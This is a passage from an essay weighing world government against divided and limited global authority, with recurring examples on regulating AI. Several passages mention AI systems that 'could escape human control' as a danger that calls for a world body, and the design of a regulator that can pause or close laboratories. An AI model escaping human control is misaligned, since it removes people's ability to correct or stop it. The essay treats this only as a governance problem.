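Andrew Rose studied the effects of country size using data on more than 200 countries between 1960 and 2000, with 27 control variables. Larger countries scored slightly better on several measures of democracy and political rights, and worse on one other measure by an amount that could be due to chance. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, thought that under a world government an ordinary citizen's chance to take part effectively would shrink almost to nothing. But Dahl himself had pointed out, with Edward Tufte, that citizens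 may reasonably give up some influence over their government in return for one that can do more. Tuvalu's government, for example, cannot stop the sea from rising, even though each voter there has a large share in choosing it.

Koenig-Archibugi offered India as evidence that a country can lack all of these conditions at once and still sustain democracy. When he wrote, India had nearly 1.2 billion people and 114 separately counted languages, and about a third of the population had recently lived on less than a dollar a day, yet it had been a democracy for most of its independent history. The example is weaker now, because Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, lowered India from "free" to "partly free" in 2021. India still shows that a poor, huge and very diverse country can stay democratic for decades, but it is less clear evidence that democracy in such a country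 is secure.

Koenig-Archibugi concluded that global democracy may be unlikely but is not impossible. This is a modest conclusion because his test is easy to pass. One exception is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. A lifelong smoker may live to 100, so not smoking is not necessary for reaching that age, but she would be unwise to count on it. Judging whether a world democracy is a reasonable bet requires estimating how likely it is.

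### Simulating a democracy the size of the world

He estimated such probabilities in *The Universal Republic*. He gathered 120 years of data on the geography, economy, culture and society of most of the world's countries, and on how long democracy lasted in each. He used a machine-learning method called the lasso to find which features best predict democracy's survival.

An ordinary statistical model gives each feature a weight and chooses the weights that fit the past most closely. With many features and few countries, this tends to produce a model that explains the past too well, by treating accidents as causes. The lasso adds a penalty for large weights. In outline, it minimises

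prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

where each β is the weight on one feature and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Features that predict little end up with a weight of exactly zero and drop out of the model.

Koenig-Archibugi next treated the world as one more country in the model, using global values for characteristics such as average income, inequality and the mix of religions and languages. He then calculated how long democracy would be likely to last there. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he reports that the probability of a world state remaining democratic in the long run is "rather high", and close to the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

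How reassuring this is depends on the average, which includes democracies that collapsed, as Germany's did in 1933. If a democracy had, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Germany recovered its democracy after other countries defeated its rulers. A world state would have no other countries to do this, so a risk that is tolerable for one democracy among many may be too high for a world state.

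The result also extrapolates beyond the model's data. This is fairly harmless for inequality and diversity, since the world's levels lie within or near the range of existing countries. The larger problem is population, because the world has more than five times as many people as India. If size makes little difference up to 1.4 billion people, it may make little difference at 8 billion, but the data cannot show that it does.

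A more serious limit is that every democracy in the data had foreign neighbours, which it could trade with, learn from, fear and send its exiles to. Because this never varied, no statistical method could estimate what difference it made. A complete world state would differ from every state so far in having no other state outside it. Koenig-Archibugi's simulation is good evidence against the claim that the world is too poor, divided or unequal for democracy, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a democracy with nobody outside it.

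In Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, Hans Leander, a board member of the Swedish branch of a group that campaigns for a world parliament, acknowledges the method's assumption that the experience of countries is an "imperfect but valuable" guide to an imagined world state. Koenig-Archibugi invites others to replace his assumptions and rerun the analysis, which is an advantage over an argument based on intuition, even where data are lacking.

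### Would the same people always lose?

A long-lasting democracy may still treat some of its citizens badly. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to a world parliament, arguing that people in some 200 states would have to accept being "continually outvoted by more than a billion Chinese and a billion Indians". Philosophers call a group that loses on nearly every issue a persistent minority, and Thomas Christiano has argued that global democracy would make the problem of persistent minorities worse.

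Nye's objection depends on the Chinese and the Indians each voting as a bloc. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi tested this in *Could global democracy satisfy diverse policy values?* (2019), using two surveys of about 50,000 people each, carried out between 2005 and 2007. Together the surveys covered 72 countries, home to 86 per cent of the world's population. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi looked at opinions on the economy, traditional morality and the environment, and weighted the answers by each country's population, as if every person had one vote.

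They estimated how unhappy a person would be with majority decisions by measuring how far her opinion on each issue lay from the median, the position with half the voters on either side. If her opinion on issue *k* is *x*ₖ and the median is *m*ₖ, her dissatisfaction is roughly the sum of the distances |*x*ₖ − *m*ₖ| over all the issues. They then compared each country with the world as a whole, looking at the average dissatisfaction and how unequally it fell on different people.

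Treated as a single country, the world came out as fairly ordinary. Its people would be about as dissatisfied as those of the average state, and the dissatisfaction would be spread somewhat more evenly. On one survey, Americans disagreed with each other about traditional morality more than humanity as a whole did. People who lost on one issue would often win on another, because opinions on the economy, morality and the environment were not closely correlated.

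Hale and Koenig-Archibugi recognised that people might support helping the poor at home but oppose helping foreigners. They therefore recalculated the results, assuming that anyone who supported public help for the poor but thought rich countries already did enough for poor ones would oppose redistribution in a world state. This changed 14.5 per cent of the answers and made the world more divided on the economy than most countries, though still within the range found among them.

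These findings seriously undermine the assumption that people agree within nations and disagree between them. They are weaker evidence about issues on which people's interests depend directly on where they live. A Chinese conservative and an American conservative may agree about marriage but disagree about which of their countries should close its coal mines first. A world parliament would spend much of its time on such questions, which the surveys did not cover.

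### Despotism and civil war

Most philosophers who reject a world state do so because they fear what it would become. Kant feared a "soulless despotism" that would end in anarchy, and Hannah Arendt feared "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". The American realist Kenneth Waltz thought the prospect of a world government would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war. Koenig-Archibugi complains that people usually repeat these warnings without evidence. Some leading theorists, including Rawls, dismissed the world state simply by referring to what Kant had written two centuries earlier.

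The complaint is justified to an extent, since whether a democracy will collapse is partly a question of fact, and the simulation gives some reason to doubt that a world democracy would be especially fragile. But Kant's fear does not depend on collapse being likely. The victims of a world tyrant would have nowhere to flee, and there would be no other states to help them or overthrow him, so even a small chance of despotism might be too much. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued on similar grounds that world government would make totalitarianism far more durable.

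Deudney argues that a world government would lack the best excuse for repression because it would have no foreign enemies. Governments often become tyrannical by using such enemies to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the silencing of critics. This argument is plausible, but rulers have also used enemies at home, such as rebels, heretics and terrorists, and a world government would still have those. It might also have foreign enemies at first. If the universal republic began with some countries and grew, as Koenig-Archibugi allows, it would face outsiders, perhaps very powerful ones, until every country had joined.

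Advocates of a world state often argue that nuclear deterrence must fail sooner or later, because a small yearly risk adds up. But a small yearly risk that a world democracy will turn into a despotism also adds up, and if the despotism were permanent, the loss might be comparable to that of a nuclear war. To make their case, advocates therefore have to compare the size of the two risks and consider how far good institutions could reduce each.

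Waltz's warning is more about how a world state would come about than about the state itself. Rousseau had already feared that only a revolution could establish a federation of Europe, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought world government was necessary, once argued for war against the Soviet Union to bring it about.

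Koenig-Archibugi rules out creating a world state by force, because with nine nuclear powers and 27 million people in active military and paramilitary service, resistance would be insurmountable. He thinks a universal republic could arise only if governments agreed to pool their sovereignty, as the American states did in the eighteenth century and the Australian colonies did in the late nineteenth. Favourable conditions would have to occur in many countries at the same time, which he admits is unlikely.

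Forming a world state by agreement would remove one cause of war, but not all of them. The American states joined their union voluntarily, and about seventy years later eleven of them fought a civil war to leave it. A world federation would also have to settle what happens to national nuclear weapons. If its largest members kept them, it could not enforce its laws against those members, the ones Dufek and Wendt most want to restrain. If they had to hand them over first, they would need to trust a government with no record. Gradual disarmament under common inspection might solve this problem, and it would look much like Deudney's union of mutual restraint.

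### Why Koenig-Archibugi wants a state and not a network

If the dangers come from gathering so much power in one place, many separate global bodies might do the work instead, one for the climate, another for trade and another for health. Koenig-Archibugi calls this polycentric democracy and has two objections to it. The first is that such bodies often claim to represent people who never elected them and cannot remove them. The second is that people's preferences on different issues depend on one another.

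A Kenyan farmer might support a world carbon tax if poor countries are compensated for it and oppose it otherwise. If a climate body asks her about the tax and a development body separately asks her about compensation, she can't give either a useful answer. If many people share her view, the climate body may adopt the tax expecting compensation, and the development body may then vote compensation down for lack of money, leaving these people with the result they like least. A single parliament could vote on the two measures as a package.

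Separate bodies can negotiate with one another, and national governments already trade concessions across subjects. National parliaments, meanwhile, often vote on related matters one at a time. The argument shows that somebody must be able to connect the issues, and an elected parliament with wide powers is one way to do that. Whether such a parliament is worth the risk depends on how many global decisions are linked and how well bodies with limited powers could coordinate those decisions.

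## The case for dividing authority between states and global bodies

Most cosmopolitans would prefer several bodies with limited powers, even badly coordinated ones, to a world parliament. Koenig-Archibugi lists more than a dozen political theorists, among them Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Seyla Benhabib, who stress that their principles do not require a world state. Much of their reasoning goes back to Kant, who thought a world republic was right in theory but recommended something weaker.

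### Kant's second best

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the three conditions for permanent peace that Kant set in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Every state must have a republican constitution, with the rule of law and representative government, because rulers go to war easily when their subjects have no say. These republics must form a federation that secures each member's freedom without acquiring state-like powers. Countries must also receive foreign visitors hospitably, but visitors may not settle without the inhabitants' agreement, or conquer them as European trading states had done in America and India.

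The second condition is surprising, because Kant thought that states, like individuals, are rationally required to leave the state of nature. In 1784 he had described a federation in which even the smallest state could rely on "a united power" for its security. In 1795 he still said that reason required an international state that would grow to include all peoples. But he settled for a voluntary association without coercive powers, as a "negative surrogate" for the world republic.

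Scholars disagree about why Kant proposed a league of states instead of a world republic, but *Perpetual Peace* gives two reasons. One is that states "do not at all want" a world republic, though that might change. The other is his fear of a "soulless despotism". Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a single power over everyone would first crush freedom and then fall apart.

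In his second reason, Kant was comparing a federation with a merger of nations under one power that had overruled the rest, which he called a universal monarchy. His ideal remained a republic of free and equal citizens. His warning therefore applies much more clearly to conquest than to a union that democracies form by consent, although later writers often treat it as an argument against any world state. The point about distance would apply to a republic too, but it was stronger when a government's orders travelled at the speed of a horse.

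### What Rawls allows

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their independence. But he also imagined that well-ordered peoples would set up an organisation to keep trade fair, a bank from which they could borrow, and a confederation resembling the United Nations. The confederation could condemn clear violations of human rights inside any country and, in grave cases, try to stop them through economic sanctions or even military intervention.

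A follower of Rawls could therefore probably accept an agency that peoples created by treaty to inspect AI laboratories, and perhaps sanctions against a government that endangered others by refusing inspection. She would have more trouble with an agency with its own army and taxes. She would also want the agency to answer to peoples through their governments, whereas a defender of the universal republic would want individuals to elect its leaders.

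Rawls's scheme depends on peoples who actually govern themselves. *Sovereignty and Global Justice* argues that popular sovereignty, properly understood, is inconsistent with the system of states he defends. The paper sets two conditions for popular sovereignty. Citizens need channels of communication to reason together and form a common will, and individuals must willingly accept membership in the same polity. A state fails the first condition if it censors its press and the second if it holds a region against its inhabitants' wishes. But a world state would also need willing members, and billions of people might not want to join. *Sovereignty and Global Justice* therefore adopts a modified version of Pogge's proposed federal scheme.

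### Pogge's many levels

Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, argued that social institutions, rather than the conduct of governments and other actors, directly fulfil or violate human rights, although those actors share responsibility for the institutions. Because global arrangements affect living conditions everywhere, he wanted to reform them through a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty". People would govern themselves through neighbourhoods, towns, provinces, states, regions and the world as a whole, with no unit dominating the others. States would lose some powers to larger units and some to smaller ones. People would divide their loyalties in the same way, so a woman in Naples might be a patriot of her city, of Italy and of Europe without having to rank them.

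Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, suggests that Kant wavered between a federation and a world republic because he believed that sovereignty could not be divided. On this view, if two authorities disagree and neither has the last word, only force can settle the matter. Pogge answers that constitutional democracies have long divided authority. In the United States, for example, none of the president, Congress, the Supreme Court or the states has final authority over everything. Their disputes are constant and once led to civil war, but they settle most of them peacefully. Pogge also saw the emerging European Union as an example of a middle way between a federation and a world republic, which Kant had missed.

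Pogge's rule for dividing decisions is that everyone significantly and legitimately affected by a decision should have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it. Smaller units give each member more influence, but they may leave out people who bear the consequences. As a rough guide, a decision belongs to the smallest unit that includes the people it significantly affects. Pogge was not writing about AI, but his rule might divide decisions about it as follows.

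| Decision | Who would decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a data centre may draw on the local water supply | The town or district | Neighbours bear most of the cost |
| Whether schools may use AI tutors | The province or state | The effects fall mainly on its own pupils |
| Who pays when medical software harms a patient | The state | Its courts and insurers deal with such injuries |
| What safety standards a product must meet in a shared market | The region, such as the EU | Products cross its internal borders freely |
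| Whether a developer may train a system that could escape human control | A world body | An accident could harm people anywhere |

The hardest question is who decides which level of government should handle a case. A data centre might seem like a matter for the town, but a company could be training a dangerous system there. If only the world body could declare a system dangerous, it could use that authority to enlarge its own powers. But a state that wanted to protect its companies would call their systems safe if the decision were left to it. Federations usgive such disputes to a court, which then has almost the final say. Pogge can reply that this is much less frightening than one ruler with the final say on everything, because a court has no army and normally has to wait for someone to bring it a case.

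Pogge also tried to show how a global rule could be enforced without a world police force. In the 1990s he proposed that governments pay a small share of the value of the natural resources they use or sell, to raise perhaps 1 per cent of the world's income for the poor. If a country did not pay, the others would put duties on its exports until they had recovered the money. Countries could treat a government that refused AI inspections similarly, by denying it advanced chips. This could put heavy pressure on a country that imports its chips, but less on one that makes its own. Countries enforcing either rule would also lose trade, so they might need a further rule to punish those that did not join in.

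### Held and Walzer

The British political theorist David Held was more willing than Pogge to give global bodies the usual instruments of government. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), he argued that democracy within a state loses much of its value when decisions made elsewhere determine what its citizens can do. He gave three tests for deciding when a problem should go to a higher level: how many people it affects across borders, how severely it affects them, and whether lower levels can deal with it effectively.

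Under all three tests, Germany would regulate a chatbot that gives Germans bad advice about their tax returns. A global body would regulate a system that helped terrorists design a virus, because the victims could be anywhere, many would die, and Germany could not protect itself by regulating only German companies. The tests can conflict. An AI system that replaced most of the world's translators would affect people in every country, some of them severely, but national governments might still be better placed to retrain the translators.

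Held's short-term reforms included a more representative Security Council and a second chamber of the United Nations. In the long run he wanted a global parliament with a limited power to raise revenue and a connected system of courts. States would also permanently transfer a growing share of their military capacity to regional and global institutions. He did not regard the result as a world state. A common democratic law would bind every institution, but different bodies would govern different matters, with no single centre above them.

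In *Governing the Globe* (2000), the American political theorist Michael Walzer arranged possible world orders in a line from a single global state to complete anarchy, and judged them by how well they would promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom. He preferred an order on the anarchic side of the middle, in which states would remain alongside a stronger United Nations, regional unions and international associations of citizens. If one of these failed to stop an injustice, another might succeed.

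Walzer admitted that this order could not guarantee peace or equality. He accepted this because he thought that cultures need political space of their own, and that a single government might do great harm with the power it needed to do good. Wendt, by contrast, expected a world state to protect small cultures from strong neighbours. A small people would do better under Wendt's state than under Walzer's order if its neighbours are a greater threat to it than a central government would be.

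Pluralism also lets countries test different rules for ordinary uses of AI. If Finland lets judges use AI to draft rulings and Uruguay forbids it, both can learn from the results without committing the whole world to one rule. But this works only if mistakes stay local and people can correct them. A country that tried a permissive rule for systems that could escape control would put other countries at risk too.

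### A regulator that dominates nobody

Republican theorists in the tradition revived by Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner define freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has the power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because his comfort depends on the master's mood. On this view, a company that can release a dangerous system whenever it likes already dominates the people it could harm, however careful it is. So does a government that can cut off another country's hospitals from the AI they rely on.

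Republicans nonetheless disagree about global institutions. Some would protect state sovereignty, some want a global republic, and others prefer something in between, such as Deudney's union for mutual restraint. In defence of sovereignty, Mikalsen (2019) argues that people can be independent of each other's arbitrary choices only where coercive public institutions regulate how they interact, so respect for persons entails norms of self-determination and non-intervention. If a foreign power overrode a country's laws to help its people, those people would depend on the foreign power's discretion. This is a strong argument for protecting the sovereignty of a state that protects its people from domination, but a weaker one if the state dominates them or cannot protect them from a foreign company.

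In Koenig-Archibugi's summary, Miriam Ronzoni argues that republicans reach such different conclusions because each prioritises only one or two of the three aims that global institutions should have. These are to bring informal power under rules, to avoid concentrating power too much, and to encourage citizens to be active and vigilant. All three matter for a global regulator that licenses the training of the largest AI models.

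The regulator can bring developers under rules only if it can enter laboratories, refuse licences and shut down a project, including one that a powerful government favours. A regulator that could act only against small companies would leave the worst domination in place. But these powers would also make the regulator dangerous. If one office wrote the rules, inspected the laboratories, judged violations and kept copies of the best models, its director might dominate everyone.

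Dividing a regulator's power among several offices makes abuse less likely, but it can also prevent a necessary shutdown. Suppose three offices must agree before the regulator can close a laboratory, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to abuse this power. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three fall is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. But if each office also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to close a laboratory that must close, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. These figures are invented, and real risks would not be independent, since a government that could threaten one office could probably threaten the others.

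A better design might let any one office order a short pause but require all three to agree to a permanent closure. One office could then act alone in an emergency without having the power to destroy a company. A corrupt office could still harass a company with repeated pauses, so the rules would have to limit how often each office could order one.

Citizens can restrain a global AI regulator only if they know what it is doing and can remove the people responsible. That would be hard because the regulator would be far away from most of them and much of its work would be technical. It could publish its inspection reports, but a report that explained exactly why a model was dangerous might help someone build another one. Elected national committees with access to the secret reports would be a reasonable compromise. The committees would also return some power to states, and their members might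 leak the secrets or use them to help companies in their own countries.

Ronzoni argues that institutional design has to balance all three aims. Koenig-Archibugi adds that determining how well a given institution would serve them requires evidence as well as philosophy. For a global AI regulator, that evidence would have to come mostly from bodies that regulate other things, such as nuclear material or banks.

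### World authority and subsidiarity in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has supported a limited world authority since *Pacem in Terris* (1963), which Pope John XXIII issued about six months after the Cuban missile crisis.

1. Public authority exists to promote the common good.
2. Some parts of the common good, such as peace and security, now concern the whole world.
3. Individual states cannot secure these parts, because none has authority over the others and their powers do not reach far enough.
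4. The moral order therefore demands a public authority whose power extends as far as the problems do.

John XXIII added that nations must establish this authority by consent. If powerful states imposed it, it might serve their interests, and people would suspect that it did. He also limited it by subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to take it well. Pius XI had used the principle in 1931 to protect families, towns and associations from the state. John XXIII used it to protect states from the world authority, which was to help them do their own work, not replace them.

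Benedict XVI renewed the proposal in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), shortly after the global financial crisis. He called for a "true world political authority" to manage the world economy, bring about disarmament, secure food supplies, protect the environment and regulate migration. The authority would be limited by law but would have effective power to make countries comply. Benedict shared Kant's fear and warned that without subsidiarity the governance of globalisation could produce "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

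Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a decision to a higher level, but it does not determine how often they will meet it. Benedict's list of tasks is long enough that the world authority he proposes might well meet Koenig-Archibugi's conditions for a state. If towns and nations cannot control a danger, subsidiarity is itself a reason to give the task to a world body.

The Vatican has since applied these ideas to AI. In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note of 2025, discussed AI governance at greater length. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the later encyclical, the note invoked subsidiarity and called for society to divide regulatory decisions among several levels.

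The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) has the full authority of papal social teaching, which the note did not. It describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour, *Rerum Novarum*. The date suggests a comparison between AI and the industrial revolution, which the pope had already made when explaining his choice of name.

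National and local bodies can sometimes safeguard the human person without a world authority. A legislature can forbid hospitals to let software alone decide which patients to treat, and a works council can object when an employer starts letting software dismiss employees. Under the principle of subsidiarity, such matters should stay with these bodies. John XXIII's argument supports a world authority only where they fail, for example where a system trained in one country endangers people in all the others. It does not settle whether a treaty with inspectors would be enough or whether the authority would need coercive powers of its own.

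### Statehood under another name

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that cosmopolitans who oppose a world state often reject a caricature of the state, in which one centre controls everything, and then expect global institutions to do things that in practice require much of what states have. His objection creates a dilemma, because global bodies that can compel a powerful country to obey look very much like a state, but without that power, the rights they are supposed to protect depend on that country's goodwill.

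The second half of the dilemma is especially awkward for cosmopolitans. As Dufek notes, they tend to blame state sovereignty both for violations of civil and political rights and for the lack of global redistribution, so it seems odd for them to rely on sovereign states for enforcement.

Some of these schemes meet Koenig-Archibugi's three conditions for a state better than others. Held's long-term proposals include binding law, revenue and armed force, so they probably describe a federal world state, whatever Held called it. Pogge's resource payments resemble a tax, but other countries would enforce them, so his scheme is borderline. Rawls's confederation could intervene by force but could not tax anyone, and Walzer's order clearly falls short of the conditions.

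Held's defenders could accept the label "world state". People fear despotism because it concentrates power, and a federal world state with few tasks, strong courts and a small army might concentrate less power than some empires have. Held's defenders would then disagree with advocates of the universal republic only about how much power to give the centre. But if they still used Kant's warning against a world state, they would have to explain why it did not apply to their own.

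Pogge instead replies that the dilemma treats compulsion as all or nothing. A government may give way because defiance would hurt it more than compliance, even if nobody could defeat its army. A global AI body that relied on national courts and trade sanctions could probably control a company in Belgium, and it might persuade a medium-sized country to abandon a dangerous project. The reply is much weaker for the United States and China, which have the most advanced projects and could best withstand sanctions. A world state formed by consent would have the same problem, because it would have no power over either country until that country joined.

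### When one decision depends on another

Koenig-Archibugi's objection about linked issues would apply even if every country obeyed every global body. Suppose an AI safety body decides whether companies must pass costly inspections before selling advanced systems, and a trade body decides whether countries must open their markets to foreign AI services. Voters worldwide elect both bodies and fall into three equal groups.

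Group A, people in exporting countries, will accept the cost of inspections only if they can sell abroad. Group B fears accidents but wants to protect its own companies from competition. Group C wants neither inspections nor open markets. But if there are inspections, it wants foreign sales to help pay for them, and if markets are open, it wants imports inspected. The three groups rank the four possible outcomes like this.

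| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Both measures | Inspections only | Neither |
| Second | Open markets only | Both measures | Both measures |
| Third | Neither | Neither | Open markets only |
| Worst | Inspections only | Open markets only | Inspections only |

If voters decide each measure separately and everyone votes according to her favourite outcome, A and B approve inspections, while B and C reject open markets. The result is inspections without open markets, which two-thirds of the voters consider the worst outcome. A parliament that compared whole packages would probably adopt both measures, since that package beats inspections alone by two groups to one, adopting neither by two to one, and open markets alone by three to none.

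Separate bodies could avoid this mistake without becoming one government. If the safety body voted first and announced the result, A and C would then support open markets, and the voters would get both measures. If the trade body voted first, however, it would reject open markets, A and C would then reject inspections, and the voters would get neither. Whoever set the timetable would therefore have considerable power. It would be better for the safety body to approve inspections on condition that markets open. The trade body would then choose between both measures and neither, and A and B would vote for both.

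Such conditions are manageable when two decisions are linked, but ten linked yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations. A parliament could not vote on so many either, but its parties can offer voters a few complete programmes and then answer for the results as a whole, whereas the head of a safety agency can always blame the trade agency for poor results.

The objection applies most directly to schemes that divide authority by subject. Held's global parliament and an assembly at the top of Pogge's scheme could each consider safety and trade together. But a decision at one level can also depend on a decision at another. A radiographer in Manila might support a global agreement to let AI replace her if the Philippines compensated her, and oppose it otherwise. The world assembly could attach minimum compensation to the agreement, but it would then be making a decision that Pogge would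 normally leave to the Philippines.

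## The case against giving any global body coercive power

Most people who want to divide authority between states and global bodies still want those bodies to have the power to make states comply. Other writers think that is already too much power. Many of these opponents are nationalists, but Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and would open most borders to migrants. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), he argued that people who care about foreigners should oppose a world state for the foreigners' sake. He later developed the argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

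### Nowhere else to go

Somin's central argument is that nobody could escape a world government's laws by moving. A woman who dislikes her government can vote against it, but her vote will almost certainly not change the result. She can change the laws she lives under by moving to another country, which Somin calls voting with your feet. Because that choice affects her life, she also has a good reason to study her options first.

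The possibility of leaving also helps people who stay. Governments compete for workers and investment, which limits how heavily they can tax and how badly they can regulate. They also learn from each other. Somin credits the example of the West with helping to end communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks Spain and Portugal probably inspired the spread of democracy in Latin America in the 1980s. A world government's mistakes would apply everywhere, and no other country would exist to show that a different policy worked better.

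Somin grants that a world government might open the borders between its provinces, so people could escape a bad provincial government more easily than they can escape a bad national one today. This is a large concession, because other countries' immigration laws now stop many people from leaving. But he argues that many governments restrict movement even inside their own territory, and that countries could admit more migrants without creating a world state.

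The argument works best for laws that mainly affect the people who live under them. A family that moves to escape high taxes or censorship does not endanger its old neighbours. But the freedom to leave also lets a company move its laboratory abroad to escape safety rules, and the laboratory may go on endangering the country it left.

### Voters who know too little

Somin also expects a world democracy to make worse decisions than a national one. Studying politics takes time, and one vote hardly ever decides an election, so most people sensibly do not bother. Many American voters do not know which party controls Congress. Somin thinks they would understand even less about a government that also dealt with the problems of Africa and China.

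Voters would find it harder to keep informed about a world government than a national one, mainly because much of what it did would happen far away from them. A voter in Ohio notices when her own roads deteriorate, but she has no such way to check what a world government is doing in Chad. The larger electorate would matter less. One chance in ten million of deciding an election is already too small to make most people read about farm policy, so reducing it to one in a billion would make little difference.

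Ignorant voters also make it easier for a demagogue to take over, and even a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up over a century. Somin suspects that a world democracy's risk would be well above 1 per cent a year, because most people have little or no experience of stable democracy. Koenig-Archibugi's simulation is some evidence against this, although it could not test a democracy with no neighbouring states.

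A world dictator might also control all the nuclear weapons. Advocates of world government count this monopoly as a benefit because it would end nuclear war between states. Somin points out that it would also end deterrence, since nobody could retaliate if the government destroyed a rebellious city as a warning to others.

### What has brought totalitarian regimes down

The argument about outside rivals draws heavily on "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan describes totalitarian regimes as trying to remake how people live and think through mass killing and imprisonment. The main ones did not last long, and he asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

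Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Their power was most secure while millions of their subjects were starving, so Caplan doubts that economic failure ended their systems. He thinks their successors mattered more. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping restored something close to private farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that grew beyond his control.

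These men had risen through the party, so it is puzzling that they changed course. Caplan argues that they did so because party leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to prevent such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea has done. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind that its rivals could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma and could stagnate for centuries, because its officials would have no other country to envy or fear.

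A totalitarian world government would still have to find reliable successors, and Caplan thinks technology could help. He thinks better surveillance of the public would matter little, because the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic near the top. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the party, and drugs that prevented ageing might keep a committed leader in power indefinitely. AI might offer other ways to make a regime permanent.

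In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists resistance, along with war and failed succession, among the things that have typically brought down totalitarian states. If resistance has mattered more than Caplan allows, surveillance is more dangerous than he thinks.

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

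| What Caplan assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew at the time | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Much of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent follows from the definition, so it is a weaker reason to keep countries separate than it seems. A totalitarian *world* government could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now. The low figure therefore does not measure how many people would live under national tyrannies. The 25 per cent is more informative. It is alarmingly high, but it also means Caplan thinks a single world state would more likely than not avoid totalitarianism.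 He wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. A country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might otherwise use it to conquer the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before any country could use it that way. His case against a world state therefore depends on a forecast about technology as well as on history.

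### "Peace and safety"

Caplan found it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doom might lead people to create a world government, which would then become totalitarian. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has built a similar scenario into a theory about the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before it ends.

Thiel explained the theory in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. He began with two stories from the early twentieth century, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic man comes to rule the world. Neither story convincingly explains why everyone submits to him. Thiel thinks people now have a reason to submit, because there are weapons that could kill everyone. A leader who talked constantly about Armageddon and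 promised "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul, could obtain powers that nobody would have given him in 1750.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe looked for this pattern in history and fiction in their first essay for the religious journal First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025). A 1946 film called *One World or None* presented Americans with a choice between worldwide control of atomic energy and death. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire kills millions of people in a fake alien attack so that the United States and the Soviet Union will unite. Thiel and Wolfe add AI, climate change and bioweapons to the fears that now make such a choice seem necessary. They object to framing the choice as "one world or none" because that leaves only one acceptable answer. Framing it as "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes people look for a third possibility, since neither option is acceptable.

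Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), adds little to the political argument. It claims that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and compares the theologian Hans Küng's project of a shared world ethic with the programme of Solovyov's Antichrist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes this Antichrist as a technology and climate regulator, but the essay does not discuss regulation. Thiel came closer to discussing it in four private lectures in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Bostrom, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. He also said tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions were features of an "Antichrist-like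 system" of international governance.

The political claim is that people should fear a world government as well as the dangers it is meant to prevent, and it does not depend on belief in the Antichrist. Frightened people accept powers they would otherwise refuse. A government that could stop a dangerous technology everywhere would have to watch everyone, and Thiel told the Hoover Institution that controlling AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke". No outside power could restrain such a government. Thiel doubts that subsidiarity would help, because control of something like nuclear weapons would have to stay at the global level.

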